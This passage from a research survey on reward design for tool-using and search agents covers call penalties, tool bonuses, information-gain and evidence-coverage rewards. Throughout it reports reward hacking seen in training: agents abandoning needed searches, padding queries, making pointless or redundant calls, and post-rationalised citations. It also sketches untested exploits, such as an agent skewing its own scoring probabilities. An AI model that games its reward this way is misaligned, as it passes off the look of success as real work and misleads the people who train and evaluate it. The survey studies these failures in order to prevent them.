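A more common design rewards a correct answer and reduces that reward with each tool call. *OTC* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models this way on question answering, cutting tool calls by up to 73.1 per cent and raising tool productivity by up to 229.4 per cent, with comparable accuracy. Tool productivity is roughly the number of correct answers per call, so, like precision, it can rise while accuracy falls. If accuracy falls from 40 to 35 per cent while calls fall from 2 to 0.5 per question, productivity rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

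According to Ye and colleagues, OTC compares each attempt with the correct attempt in its group that made the fewest calls, so the target changes as the agent learns. A correct answer that took two calls earns full credit if no other correct attempt in the group made fewer, but it earns less if another succeeded with one. A single lucky guess from memory would set the target at zero calls.

*AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy in a direct comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with exact match falling by 14.2 per cent in one case. This is weak evidence about the original method because the comparison used a reimplementation, as OTC's code is not public, and allowed only one tool call per question. AdaTIR's own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, gained 6.6 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 44.4 per cent fewer calls, but that gain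 is only two problems out of 30.

Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it drifted towards making no tool calls at all. Such an agent has little chance of recovering, because GRPO then has no attempts with tool calls to compare with those without. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *HiPRAG* that simple penalties on length or on the number of searches can suppress retrieval even when a question requires it. Penalties on searches that add little information can also lead agents to avoid searching.

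Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, blame penalties that treat easy and hard questions alike. They define tool abuse as a tendency to make redundant calls when another solution would do as well, or nearly as well. In ordinary training almost every attempt uses tools, so the group rarely shows whether the model could have managed without them. Chen and colleagues therefore forbid tools in at least two of the sixteen attempts at each question. They then multiply each attempt's reward by

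d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))

where d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the attempt's number of tool calls, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, an attempt that makes two calls more than the minimum keeps 45 per cent of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, and 92 per cent if only two did. As with Peng and colleagues' length penalty, the charge falls mainly on questions the model can already answer.

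On four question-answering tests that require search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method reached an average F1 of 51.6, against 46.8 with plain GRPO, and made 2.08 calls per question instead of 2.87. On five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 per cent, but the number of calls hardly changed (0.96 against 0.99). The main comparison does not include OTC, and the method also changes how much weight training gives to individual words, so the results do not isolate the effect of scaling the penalty by difficulty. The published formula also has the odd effect of punishing formatting errors less when the model makes more tool calls, because a badly formatted attempt scores −1 and the penalty multiplies that score by a number below 1.

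### Bonuses that pay for useless calls

Some developers worry instead that an agent will ignore a tool it needs. This has come up mainly with models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of the picture. A common remedy is to give a bonus only to attempts that use the tool and answer correctly. But the easiest way to earn the bonus is to make a pointless call on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway.

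Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much the tool itself helps. At regular points in training, they tested the same model with and without the tool. They counted call gains, which are questions the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it, and call harms, which are the reverse.

One experiment compared a reward for correctness alone with one that added a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that used the tool. In Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training on the tool, the bonus increased calls both on questions the model needed help with and on questions it could already answer. Both call gains and call harms rose, while the chance that a call would fix an answer the model otherwise got wrong improved only modestly. In Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, the bonus changed little.

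Yet the agent did need to call the tool more often on some questions. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training for correctness alone, and still got wrong when it had the tool. It had not called the tool in 271 of 370 cases, and in a sample of 100 of these they judged that it should have done so in 82. In the other 99 cases, it cropped the wrong region 52 times. In another 37, the crop contained the answer but the model still got the question wrong, so calling the tool doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the result. A flat bonus can't correct either problem, because it is the same for a good crop and a bad one as long as the final answer is right.

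Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found a similar pattern in questions about the positions of objects in a photograph. At the start of training, their 7-billion-parameter agent used the crop tool in about 20 per cent of its attempts. The table shows tool use at the end of training and the best accuracy on the 3DSRBench test set. Two of the runs added an entropy term, which encourages exploration by rewarding the model for varying its choice of words.

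| Training | Attempts that used the tool (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2 | 59.2 |
| Correctness and tool bonus | 100 | 59.9 |
| Correctness only, tool forbidden | 0 | 58.1 |
| Correctness and entropy term | 3 | 62.9 |
| Correctness and entropy term, tool forbidden | 0 | 57.8 |

The bonus raised tool use to 100 per cent and improved accuracy by 0.7 points, but that gain is too small to mean much because the language model that read off the agents' answers disagreed with human checkers on about 4 per cent of a sample. On a separate test of depth perception, the agent scored 77.6 per cent before training with the bonus and 74.5 per cent after it. The extra calls also added little new evidence. Midway through training, the agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the agent without it, but the crops overlapped just as much.

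Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus designed to disappear once tool use on a question passed a target rate, combined with a penalty for too many calls in one attempt. Tool use still rose to nearly 100 per cent within 20 training steps.

The best result came from the agent that explored most widely, although it had almost stopped using the tool by the end. The entropy term helped only when the tool was available, which suggests that crops taken early in training taught the model something it could later use without them. Kim and colleagues call this scaffolding. The 5-point gap between the two runs with the entropy term is better evidence for scaffolding than the 1-point gap between the two runs without it. A penalty on calls could therefore be harmful early in training, when the agent is still learning from them.

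### Budgets with slack

A budget charges only for calls above a limit that depends on the task. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, at IBM, set the limit from a reference solution that makes n calls:

B = n + ⌈βn⌉

penalty = −α × max(0, calls − B)/B

Here α and β are both 0.5, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A task whose reference solution makes 4 calls has a budget of 6, so the agent receives no penalty for 5 or 6 calls and a penalty of 0.25 for 9. The penalty has a weight of 0.15, so each call above the budget lowers the combined reward by 0.0125. Completing one more of the four required steps adds 0.125, which offsets ten excess calls. The penalty term does not encourage the agent to skip necessary calls, because it gives no reward for staying further below the budget. The slack also limits the effect of GRPO's normalisation, because the term is zero for every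 attempt within the budget and so cannot turn a one-call difference between such attempts into a strong signal.

Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the term by retraining a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without it, and again with a budget that had no slack (β = 0). The table gives scores on three tool-use benchmarks.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
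| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the model trained with the strict budget did worse than the model trained with no efficiency term. The model without the term still improved on BFCL, so a reward for completing more steps does not always lead to the runaway calling that Tian and colleagues saw. Abdelaziz and colleagues also used several other reward terms to score the quality of each call, and they capped attempts at ten turns, while Tian and colleagues allowed 32.

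The size of these differences should be interpreted cautiously. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated their training data with a different model but kept the same reward, the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as when they removed the slack. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that multi-turn scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt or the way the software formats earlier turns.

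Ye and colleagues fix a budget for each task before training, so it does not tighten as the agent improves. A judge model reduces a successful recorded attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget B. The model also lists the pieces of evidence that those steps uncover. The cost of an attempt is

u = calls/B + (1 − share of the evidence found)

with repeated calls counted twice. A correct answer then earns 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)), where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. With a budget of 4 and γ = 1, a correct answer that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. A correct answer from memory, with no calls and no evidence, also earns 1.00, so skipping every call is no better than spending the whole budget. A wrong answer earns partial credit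 for the evidence it found, but always less than any correct answer.

To keep the agent from getting stuck at zero calls, Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful attempt to each group. If every new attempt fails without making a call, the recorded one raises the group's average reward, so training pushes the agent away from the failed attempts. None of their three models, of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, collapsed, but the 27-billion-parameter model did when trained with the conventional reward at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps. Because they changed the reward and the group together, the comparison does not show which change prevented the collapse.

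### Rewarding necessary searches

A budget limits the number of calls but does not separate useful calls from useless ones. Wu and colleagues try to do that for each step of a search agent's work. Their agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, and each step either runs a search or relies on what the model already knows. For every search, the software also puts the query to the model without any search results. If a judge model finds that this answer matches the conclusion the agent reached after searching, the search was unnecessary. For every step without a search, another model checks the content for errors, and an error counts as a missed search. The reward is

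R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × s

where A is 1 for a correct answer, F is 1 for the right format, and s is the share of steps that are neither unnecessary nor missed searches. A correct, well-formatted attempt with three good steps out of four earns 1.3. A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, however well the agent searched.

The table shows average results over seven question-answering tests for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The middle two rows come from versions of the reward that scored only one kind of step. The last two columns give the percentage of searches that were unnecessary and the percentage of other steps that should have been searches.

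| Steps that the bonus judged | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Missed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Steps without a search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Discouraging only unnecessary searches made the agent miss more of the necessary ones. Discouraging missed searches produced most of the gain in accuracy, and judging both kinds of step gave the best accuracy. In the same set-up, the agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Jin and colleagues' Search-R1.

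Wu and colleagues also report that unnecessary searches fell from over 27 per cent to 2.3 per cent, but the higher figure comes from earlier systems. Their own 7-billion-parameter model was already at 5.2 per cent without the bonus. The accuracy measure is also lenient. It accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, so an agent could pass by listing several candidates. An agent could also exploit the bonus by padding its reasoning with easy, correct steps to raise s. In practice, raising the bonus's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 62.5 per cent, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shorter, more conservative plans.

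### When fewer calls is what the designer wanted

A fall in tool use is not in itself evidence of hacking. Ye and colleagues point out that a reasonable number of calls depends on how many the task requires and how much the user will give up for a better chance of success. If a designer scores an agent by its accuracy minus k points per call, saving calls is an improvement as long as it loses fewer than k points of accuracy per call saved. Wu and colleagues' agent searched less and answered more accurately, so it is better whatever the value of k. Ye and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls on four question-answering tests but also succeeded less often, so whether it improved depends on k. To let the user choose, they train each model with two different penalties for tool calls, and a tag in the prompt selects which one applies.

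The number of calls alone is not enough to tell whether a model is skipping unnecessary calls or avoiding useful ones. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model's use of image tools fell from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training, and interprets the fall as learned efficiency. Kim and colleagues' most accurate agent also almost stopped calling its tool, which makes that interpretation plausible. But Ma and colleagues' hard cases show that a model can improve overall and still fail to call the tool on questions where it would help. A designer therefore has to test the same model with and without the tool and compare its accuracy on the questions that need it.

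Wu (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that models often misjudge whether they need a tool, so an agent's decision not to call one is a poor guide to whether it was needed. Simple predictors trained on the models' internal activations made better decisions than the models themselves for most of the open models tested. If the designer wanted an answer based on evidence, skipping a search may not be a saving even when the answer is correct.

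## Experiments on rewarding information gain from searches

An information-gain reward, unlike a budget for tool calls, scores each search on how much the documents it returned help the model reach the correct answer. Agents can game this score, and researchers have seen it lead them to search too little, search too much or write bad queries.

### Why designers pay for each search

When every attempt at a question fails, a reward for the final answer gives GRPO no difference to learn from. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) add in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* that even when the rewards differ, GRPO can't identify which turn caused the difference.

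*IG-Search*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, describes five failed attempts to answer who directed the film that won the Best Picture award for 1994. In one, the agent searched for that year's winner and retrieved a page naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, but after a poor second search it named the film's producer. In another, it searched for "best picture movies", got a general page about the award and guessed Steven Spielberg. Both answers score zero, so training does not favour the better query. At the start of training, about 58 per cent of questions had only zero-scoring answers, and 10 per cent still did at the end.

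Rewarding correct answers can also reinforce searches that contributed nothing. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the widely used 2018 Wikipedia collection lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained on exact match alone still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably by guessing from memory. It answered 866 of them correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, so training reinforced whatever searches it had made in the correct attempts.

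### Three ways to score a search

The simplest measure checks whether the retrieved text contains the answer. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train an agent that answers questions in a conversation. For a short reference answer, a search scores 1 if the answer appears in the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise. For a long one, the score is the F1 overlap between the passages and the answer. The agent receives the score of its best search, weighted by 0.5, so repeating a successful search earns nothing more. This measure can reward irrelevant searches, because a name or a year can appear in a passage unrelated to the question.

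The second measure uses the model's own probabilities. Wang, Dai and colleagues' method, IGPO, compares how likely the model is to give the correct answer before and after each turn. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the gain from turn t is

gain = log p(answer | everything up to turn t) − log p(answer | everything up to turn t − 1)

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 5 per cent at first, 20 per cent after one search and 40 per cent after a second. The gains in natural log probability are 1.39 and 0.69. Their sum, 2.08, depends only on the first and last probabilities, so a search that leaves the probability unchanged adds nothing. Rewarding these gains resembles potential-based shaping, but the potential does not return to zero at the end, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the best.

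A turn contains reasoning and a query as well as documents, and IGPO's gain does not separate their effects. Liang and colleagues try to isolate the documents by comparing them with random ones:

IG = log π(a\* | real documents) − (1/N) Σ log π(a\* | random documents)

Here a\* is the correct answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and the sum runs over N = 3 sets of random documents. Each log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens so that long and short answers are comparable. The random documents come from searches for other questions in the same training batch. The software keeps the query and all earlier turns the same but also replaces the short summary that the agent writes after each search.

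In the paper's worked example, the question is "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The agent's search returned a page about Wilhelm Wundt that also named his father, Maximilian Wundt. The average log-probability per token of the correct answer was −1.82 with this page and −3.54 with random documents. The gain is the difference, 1.72, so the page made each token of the answer about 5.6 times as likely on average.

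Using random documents as the baseline instead of an empty context keeps the length of the text similar. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 0.430 with random documents, 0.414 with the search engine's lowest-ranked results for the same query, and 0.403 with an empty context. The empty-context baseline did no better than training without any information-gain reward.

### A likelihood ratio under another name

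A footnote in *IG-Search* acknowledges that the measure is a log-likelihood ratio, not information gain in Claude Shannon's sense. Shannon's information gain is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty across all possible answers, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

The likelihood ratio is a safer training reward than entropy reduction. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, point out that an entropy reward can reward an agent for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose a model is split evenly between a right and a wrong answer, and a misleading page moves it to 95 per cent on the wrong one. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so the agent receives a reward of 0.49. The log-likelihood ratio for the right answer is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30, a large penalty.

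Hu and colleagues therefore train on a likelihood ratio too. They sample a dozen answers with and without the retrieved evidence, group those that mean the same thing, and reward the model when the evidence raises the probability of the correct group. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 29.9 per cent without this reward, and 32.7, 31.5, 34.6, 30.4 and 32.0 per cent with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Every weight beat training without the reward, but accuracy varies so irregularly with the weight that the peak at 0.6 may be partly luck.

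A reward based on a likelihood ratio is the same for raising the correct answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent as for raising it from 10 to 100 per cent, although the agent would still almost certainly answer wrongly in the first case. Calculating the ratio also requires the correct answer, so it can't be used for open-ended questions without an answer key.

### What the agent did when safeguards were missing

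Liang and colleagues do not add the gain to the combined reward. They first compute the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer's F1 score and a check that the agent's summaries contain the correct answer. Then they raise or lower the advantage of the query's tokens only:

advantage of each query token = ordinary advantage + 0.3 × gain / number of tokens in the query

This happens after GRPO has divided by the group's standard deviation, so the weight of 0.3 has the same effect even when every answer in the group is wrong. The gain also passes through three filters before it enters the formula. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model performed when Liang and colleagues removed one safeguard at a time. Accuracy is the average exact match over seven tests.

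| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| No clipping of extreme gains | 0.420 |
| No dead zone | 0.416 |
| No division by query length | 0.408 |
| No information-gain reward | 0.403 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

The worst result came from treating negative gains like positive ones. A gain is negative when the real documents make the correct answer less likely than random documents do, and about 27 per cent of searches had gains below −0.5 throughout training. Penalising negative gains at full strength taught the agent to avoid searching. Searches per attempt fell steadily towards 1.0, while in the full method they settled at about 1.85.

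Liang and colleagues describe this as learning to stop searching altogether, but by their own count the agent still made about one search per attempt. It may have stopped at one because, at the start of training, the first search in an attempt had an average gain of about 0.45 and the second a gain near zero, so a second search offered little reward to offset the risk of a penalty.

The full method multiplies negative gains by 0.1, so a gain of −2 counts as −0.2. Setting the multiplier to zero worked less well, because bad queries then carried no penalty.

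The second exploit was query padding. If each token of a query receives the whole bonus, the agent earns more by writing a longer query. With a gain of 1.72, each token would receive 0.52, so a 5-token query would earn 2.6 and a 20-token query 10.3. When the bonus was not divided by the query's length, the agent wrote abnormally long queries, and accuracy fell to 0.408. Dividing it fixes the total at 0.52 whatever the query's length. The evidence for padding is weaker than for search avoidance, because Liang and colleagues describe the long queries but publish no measurements of their length.

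The other two safeguards deal with errors in the score. The dead zone sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. Such gains are common when the model already knows the answer. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the agent found a page that gave the right year, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. The extra date made the model slightly less sure of 1889, so the gain was −0.24. Without the dead zone, training would have penalised a good query. The dead zone set 36 per cent of gains to zero at step 50 and 28 per cent at step 200.

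Soft clipping compresses gains above 3 so that a few extreme values don't dominate an update. A gain g above 3 becomes 3 + log(1 + g − 3), so a gain of 6 becomes about 4.4, and larger gains earn only slightly more.

Each ablation is a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Across three runs with different random seeds, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.005 for the full method and 0.008 for a similar baseline without the gain reward. The drops from negative gains at full strength and from padding are much larger than these deviations. The 0.010 drop without clipping is less certain. So is the conclusion that search avoidance left the agent worse off than having no information-gain reward, because those two scores differ by only 0.012.

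### Whether the agent gamed the full signal

Liang and colleagues argue that, with all the safeguards in place, the agent's gains did not come from gaming the score, partly because of how the gains varied with search order. The first search in an attempt should usually add the most, because the agent has no evidence yet. From the first training step, first searches had higher average gains than second ones, and second ones higher than third ones. During training, the average rose from about 0.45 to 0.92 for first searches and from near zero to 0.32 for second ones, but the gap remained. Liang and colleagues reason that an agent gaming the score would have inflated all the gains alike and closed the gap. This rules out only uniform inflation, since an agent that inflated mainly the first search's gain would preserve the order.

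They also found that gains were higher in attempts that ended in a correct answer, and that this difference grew. This is weak evidence, because the same model writes the answers and computes the gains. When it assigns a high probability to the correct answer, it will tend both to give that answer and to compute a large gain.

The better evidence comes from measurements that don't use the model's probabilities. Throughout training, more of the agent's searches returned documents containing the correct answer than those of two comparison agents trained without the information-gain reward. The final agent also searched less on simple questions, averaging 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on questions that need several, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for a baseline trained without the reward. It was 2.1 to 3.5 points more accurate than that baseline at each of four model sizes,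 from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. An agent that had learned only to inflate its score would be unlikely to show all three improvements. Some of the rise in gains could still have come from gaming the reward, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

### The same idea in other researchers' hands

Independent tests of the turn-by-turn version gave less favourable results. Wang, Dai and colleagues report that IGPO consistently beat strong baselines. Zhao and colleagues reimplemented it and compared it with a reward for exact match alone, using the same training questions, software and document collection for both, after adding the missing documents. They tested three models with two formats for tool calls. The instruction-tuned models had already learned one of these, Hermes, and the other is the simpler marked-up format from Search-R1. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy in per cent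 and the average number of searches per question, which was limited to four.

| Model and format | Exact match only | IGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 / 1.72 | 49.1 / 2.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 / 2.13 | 42.9 / 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 / 2.09 | 33.8 / 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 / 2.11 | 38.1 / 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 | 45.5 / 1.99 | 29.7 / 1.00 |

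IGPO did better than exact match alone in only one of the five settings, by half a point. In the first row, it reached nearly the same accuracy with 74 per cent more searches. Zhao and colleagues ran these two agents on 2,000 further questions to see what the extra searches did. The IGPO agent averaged 3.00 searches and the exact-match agent 2.00. Of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved, 40 per cent overlapped with those from its earlier searches, compared with 4 per cent for the exact-match agent.

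Zhao and colleagues call this over-searching. They explain that IGPO gives a reward at every step, so when the answer is wrong, the gains dominate the update and push the agent to keep searching. This explanation is incomplete, because the gains add up to the total change in probability, and a search that doesn't change the probability earns nothing. Another cause may be that gains also reward confirmation. In another version of the Wundt example in *IG-Search*, a second search earned a gain of 0.74 although the first had already returned the answer, because seeing the name again raised the model's confidence in it.

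Whether over-searching counts as hacking depends on how much the designer wants to avoid extra searches. On the 2,000 questions, the IGPO agent was slightly more accurate, at 66.1 per cent against 64.0. Training also does not fully explain the high overlap. When Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained model the same search histories and asked it for the next query, 36 per cent of the documents it retrieved overlapped too. Most of the repetition therefore came from continuing to search after the useful documents had appeared.

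In the last row of the table, the agent failed in the opposite way, making exactly one search per question. This suits questions about a single fact, such as those in PopQA, where it scored 43.3 per cent against 41.3 for the agent trained on exact match alone. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, it scored 6.9 per cent against 25.2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the base model, which follows instructions poorly, making its answer probabilities too noisy to guide training. The result also resembles the search avoidance that Liang and colleagues saw with full-strength penalties, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this as an explanation.

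These comparisons depend on the training set-up. When Zhao and colleagues used the original collection, which has missing documents, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points and the ranking of the training methods changed. The drop was larger than the differences between most of the methods. A reported advantage of a point or two for one kind of search reward may not hold on another document collection.

### A recall bonus that raised the reward but not accuracy

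A designer who knows which facts a question depends on can reward the agent for finding them, without using the model's probabilities to calculate the reward. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on questions they had built from linked Wikipedia entries, so they knew which people, places or things the agent had to identify. A small model judged which of these appeared in the retrieved text, and attempts that ended in a wrong answer received a recall bonus based on the share found.

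The published formula is

reward = max(correctness + λ × recall, 1)

As printed, the function gives every attempt a score of at least 1. At λ = 0.9, a wrong answer with half the entities found would score max(0.45, 1) = 1, the same as a correct answer with nothing found. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say the function ensures that only a correct answer can earn the top score, which is true only if "max" is a misprint for "min". With "min", that wrong answer earns 0.45 and every correct answer earns exactly 1.

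With λ = 0.9, the average reward stayed about 0.2 higher during training than without the bonus, but accuracy was no better. The table gives percentage accuracy on three tests of difficult web research.

| Test | No bonus | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

The higher reward came from failed attempts that had found some of the entities. This isn't clear evidence of an exploit, because the gap stayed at about 0.2 throughout training, and it would have widened if the agent had been learning to collect entities instead of answering. However, a designer who watched only the average reward would have thought the agent with the bonus was better.

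Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bonus did not help. The agent receives it at the end of the attempt, so the search that found an entity gets no more credit than the others. The training questions may also have been easy enough for the correctness reward to teach most of what the agent needed. Their selection of questions supports the second reason. They kept only questions that the starting model answered between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and trained with eight attempts per question. Even at a success rate of one in four, all eight attempts fail only about 10 per cent of the time, so the bonus was rarely the only signal to learn from.

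### Which words receive the credit

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested the first reason directly by giving the same credit in two ways. They wrote 14,000 training questions, each divided into smaller steps with known supporting passages, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. They compared three measures of what a search had found:

- Evidence coverage is the share of steps whose supporting passages the agent has retrieved.
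- Coverage with dependencies counts a step only if the agent has also found the evidence for the steps it depends on.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A single search identified the king and the dynasty of his father, Narathu, but found nothing that linked the two men. The search scored 0.67 on coverage and 0.33 on coverage with dependencies. All three measures reward only progress beyond the agent's previous best, so retrieving the same passage again earns nothing.

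In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues added the total search credit to the answer's reward with a weight of 0.25, so every word in the attempt shared it. In the other, they gave each search's credit to the words of its own query, after comparing that credit with the credit for the same-numbered search in other attempts at the question. The table shows average F1 on seven tests. Rewarding only the answer gave 51.3.

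| Measure | Added to the answer's reward | Given to each query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Answer match | 52.7 | 53.5 |

Giving credit to each query worked better for all three measures, though only slightly for coverage with dependencies. The link between a query and its own credit also mattered. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, keeping the total the same, average F1 fell from 54.3 to 52.2 for coverage and from 53.5 to 50.4 for answer match. The agent trained with shuffled answer-match credits did worse than one trained with no search reward.

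Their results also weaken the usual argument for these rewards, which is that answer scores provide no signal when every attempt fails. Coverage reached 52.1 when they gave search credit only in groups whose answer scores tied, and 54.0 when they gave it only in the other groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups where the answer scores differed. Each restriction also reduces the total credit, so the comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

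The agent trained with coverage credit showed no sign of exploiting it. On 1,200 separate questions, it averaged 2.55 searches and found 32.0 per cent of the needed evidence, compared with 2.45 searches and 27.5 per cent for the agent trained on answers alone. But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, they answered about equally well, so there was little sign that the reward improved how the agent used evidence. Coverage credit also needs supporting passages marked for every training question, whereas the probability-based measures need only an answer key.

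### Exploits that nobody has yet observed

Search avoidance, query padding and redundant searching all appeared in training runs. The formulas could also allow other such behaviours, which these experiments neither found nor ruled out.

The most discussed possibility is that the model changes the probabilities used to score it. In *IG-Search*, the model that writes the queries also supplies these probabilities. Suppose training made it less likely to give the right answer from memory, so that the log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" with random documents fell from −3.54 to −5.00. The same query and page would earn a gain of 3.18 instead of 1.72. GRPO does not directly push the model this way, because it assigns credit to the words of the query, and the answer probabilities are not actions the agent takes. But all the parameters change together, so the probabilities could drift anyway, and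 training would then reinforce queries that had not improved.

The average gain rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 during training, but some of that rise may have come from changes in the model used for scoring rather than from better searches. Scoring the same documents with a frozen copy of the original model would separate the two causes, but Liang and colleagues do not report this test.

The agent could also inflate the measured gain through its summaries. The real context includes the summary that the agent wrote after the search, and the random contexts replace it with a summary from another question. If the agent wrote the correct answer there from memory, the measured gain would rise even if its documents were useless. The agent's ordinary reward also encourages this, because part of it depends on the correct answer appearing in a summary. The agent could also list several candidates to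 make it more likely that one is right. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness, because it gives a reward of 0.2 when the correct answer appears in evidence notes that the agent writes itself.

A third possibility is that the agent exploits the weak penalties meant to stop it from avoiding searches. Suppose one search returns a misleading page with a gain of −2 and the next returns a correction with a gain of +2. Weighted equally, the two cancel, but if negative gains are multiplied by 0.1, the agent earns 1.8 for the pair. Like the cyclist rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, the agent could gain reward by alternating between misleading pages and corrections. The limit of five searches per attempt restricts this, and the agent's average of under two searches gives no sign that it happened.

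Some designs reduce these risks by not rewarding the searching agent for information gain. Zhong and colleagues compute a gain much like IGPO's but use it during training to decide when to prompt the agent to reconsider or to start a second attempt from a promising point. *Dr. Free* (2026) rewards the component that writes training questions when the evidence makes the answer more likely than any shortcut does, ignoring negative gains and limiting positive ones. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to choose which partial searches to continue, but it keeps more of the risk because it also rewards some unfinished attempts according to their accumulated gain.

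## Experiments on rewarding faithfulness to evidence

An information-gain reward favours searches whose results make the correct answer more likely, but an agent can find the right documents and still answer from memory. When Huang and colleagues rewarded an agent for the evidence it retrieved, it found more evidence but showed little sign of using it better. Several groups have therefore tried to reward the use of evidence directly. They call this faithfulness, a word with three meanings in this literature:

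- Support: the sources that the agent cites back up its claims.
- Dependence: the answer rests on what the agent retrieved, so different documents would have led to a different answer or a different route to it.
- Transparency: the reasoning that the agent writes down reflects how it reached the answer.

An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others. If it answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, the page supports the answer, but the answer did not depend on it.

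### Support without dependence

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish whether a cited document supports a statement from whether the model relied on that document to produce it. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. For example, if a model already knew that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looked for a page that agreed, its citation of that page is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader cannot detect it by checking the page, because the output would be the same if the model had relied on the page.

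Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to answer from documents, for post-rationalisation. They took a short phrase from each answer, added it to another document where it meant little, and asked the question again. A model that then cites the altered document is probably matching words, not relying on the content. Command R+ cited it in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited. These rates exclude answers in which the phrase did not reappear.

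In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) applied a stricter version of the test to search agents. They counted every answer and subtracted the rate at which the model cites the same document without the added phrase. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it, including Jin and colleagues' Search-R1, and gave all four models the same five passages for each question. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage even though the passage that supported the claim was still available.

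| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
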